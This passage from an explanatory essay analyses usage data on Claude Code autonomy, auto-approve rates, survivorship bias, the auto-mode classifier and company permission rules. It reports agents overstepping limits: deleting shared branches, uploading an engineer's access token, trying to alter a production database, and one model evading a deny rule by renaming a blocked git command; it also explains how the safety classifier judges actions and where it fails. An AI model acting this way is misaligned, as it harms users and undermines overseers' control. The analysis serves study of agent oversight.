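Usage records show what people did with the controls, which surveys and interviews can't reliably show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed sessions in Claude Code. It measured turns, each running from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

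| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user auto-approved everything | about 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | over 40%, among people with about 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, among people with around 10 sessions | about 9%, among more experienced people |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeded | under 25 minutes, in early October 2025 | over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |

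The first two rows compare users by experience, and the third compares dates. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users, the opposite of what we would expect if experience generally led people to restrict agents. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

Both rates can rise together because a developer can stop the same action either by refusing a permission prompt or by interrupting the agent. Suppose the shop owner wants only a new date format, but the agent tries to edit the orders page. If she reviews every step, the agent asks first and she refuses, which doesn't count as an interruption. If she has turned on auto-approve, the agent starts editing at once, and she has to interrupt it when she notices.

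Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder instead emphasized that these users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. That reading is also fair, since they left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

An interruption rate per turn can also be misleading if the turns differ in length. Suppose new users' turns contain 10 actions on average and experienced users' turns contain 30. For 100 turns each, the rates of interruption would then be:

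- New users: 5 interruptions in 1,000 actions, or 0.5%.
- Experienced users: 9 interruptions in 3,000 actions, or 0.3%.

With these invented numbers, experienced users interrupt more turns but allow more actions per interruption. Anthropic's published rates don't show whether this happened.

People also interrupted agents for reasons other than overreach. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or make a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive", a category that combines overreach with ordinary slowness. Some of the corrections may also have concerned unrequested changes. Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons, so the shares are approximate.

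The agent's behaviour also affects how much people have to intervene. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of the times it stopped itself, it was asking for approval or confirmation before acting. An agent that asks before restyling a page gives its user a chance to refuse even when auto-approve is on.

### How departures could distort the comparison

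Anthropic compared the many people who have used Claude Code for a few sessions with the fewer who have used it for hundreds, rather than following the same people as they gained experience. Those who disliked the agent are the most likely to have stopped using it.

Suppose 100 people start using it, and each has the same number of sessions. Twenty always use auto-approve and 80 approve every step, so the auto-approve rate is 20%. Then 50 of the cautious users get fed up and leave. Among those who remain, the rate is

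20 / (20 + 30) = 40%.

The rate has doubled without anyone changing a setting. The same departures could also hide a change in the interruption rate. If the users most annoyed by the agent interrupted it constantly before they quit, the experienced users who remained would look more content than the original group was.

The group with 750 sessions also used the agent unusually heavily. The auto-approve comparison covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that much have a strong reason to avoid approval prompts, whether or not they trust it.

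Anthropic doesn't list users quitting among its caveats, but it notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. New users may have kept the default because they hadn't found the alternative. So some of the increase could come from people setting up the tool as they had always wanted it rather than from growing trust. Tracking the same people from their first session, including those who left, would help separate these explanations.

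The longest turns grew longer over time, which is evidence of greater autonomy, though only for a small share of the work. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suggested that people were also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

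Duration is only a rough measure of freedom because it also depends on how fast the model and the computer are. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They seem to have needed to intervene less, but people who work for an agent's developer aren't typical users.

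### Automatic approval as the default

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default, with a second AI model (the classifier) reviewing risky actions in place of the user. The main alternatives in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, give the agent these freedoms:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
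|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands |
| Plan | Read files, and run commands that the classifier approves |
| Auto | Everything, subject to automatic checks |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without those checks |

To justify the change, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts (in March it had reported 93%). It acknowledged that most prompts were probably for harmless commands, which would explain a high approval rate, but argued that a rate this high also meant many people were clicking without reading.

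The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, 13 times the rate for individual actions. A plan describes the whole job, so users can more easily notice that the agent intends to upgrade a library or restyle a page. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted to adjust the plan. Still, the difference is consistent with Huang and colleagues' observation that participants put much of their effort into deciding what the agent would do before it began.

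Many users had already turned off most permission prompts. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users had either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Auto mode adds a check for these users but removes one for developers who had been reading every prompt carefully.

Anthropic built the classifier partly because it was concerned about overreach. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the company published in March, lists internal incidents in which agents took initiative nobody had intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches, which are separate lines of work in a project. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a production database.

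The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something harmful. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized unless the user's messages cover it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

In the March version, edits to files inside the project skipped the classifier, because developers can review and undo them through version control. Auto mode might therefore stop an agent from wiping the shop's database, but it wouldn't stop one from restyling the orders page. It mainly addresses overreach that destroys or exposes something. Developers still have to catch unrequested edits, the main complaint on Cursor's forum in 2025, by reading the diff.

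Automated review did better than human review in Anthropic's tests. In the main experiment, a research vendor showed more than 1,000 paid testers a dangerous command midway through a coding session. Most testers approved it, and they became less careful as sessions went on. Auto mode blocked most of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unintended harm was also more common in those with manual approval.

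The experiment is good evidence that people get careless about prompts, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because people chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a small earlier test, auto mode's classifier allowed some real overeager actions. Anthropic found that it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

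Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it charges for the work agents do, and agents that run for longer do more of it. In its announcement, Anthropic said that auto mode made its newer models more practical to leave running for hours, and that team and enterprise customers who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests. That difference may reflect which customers adopted auto mode, and more pull requests also give colleagues more to review.

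The new default makes later usage data harder to interpret. Before August, people usually had to choose to give up the prompts. Afterwards, users on affected plans who had never set a preference started in auto mode, so a rise in automatic approval would be weak evidence of trust. They could switch back by pressing two keys, but many software users leave defaults alone.

### Company rules that limit agents

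Employers can limit an agent regardless of what individual developers prefer. After the December 2025 interruption involving its agent Kiro, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The rule is consistent with Amazon's explanation that misconfigured access, not AI, was to blame. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered agents' access.

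In March 2026 the Financial Times reported a second rule at Amazon, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had told staff in an internal note that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of its retail business. The note would be compatible with the denial if Amazon did this without a rule specific to AI, for example by slowing down every change to the checkout system, but outsiders can't tell what engineers had to do.

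Even if the sign-off rule existed, it would have restricted what reached customers, not how engineers used agents beforehand. Roytburg says Amazon was pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools at the same time, so the company could have wanted both more code from agents and stricter control over where it went.

Anthropic was also more cautious with large organizations, but only temporarily. In August 2026 auto mode was still opt-in for enterprise customers and for companies that reached Claude through cloud providers, to give their administrators time to review it. Anthropic planned to change this within about a month. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the default for terminal sessions and for VS Code from version 2.1.283, without limiting it to particular plans. That default was in place by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it.

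Administrators can still set their own limits. They can choose a different default, turn auto mode off or, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains, share one set of permission rules with every developer in the organization. A deny rule blocks a tool or command in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions. The shop owner could block the command that publishes her site and let the agent do everything else unattended. An agent might get around the rule, as Mythos 5 did when it gave the blocked git command another name, so she would be safer if the agent also had no login details for the live site.

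Companies have used the same central settings to give agents more freedom. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, partly to avoid maintaining lists of permitted commands by hand. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because engineers tired of approval prompts were starting to bypass the checks altogether. From mid-May, auto mode's classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic chose these customers as examples to promote auto mode. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
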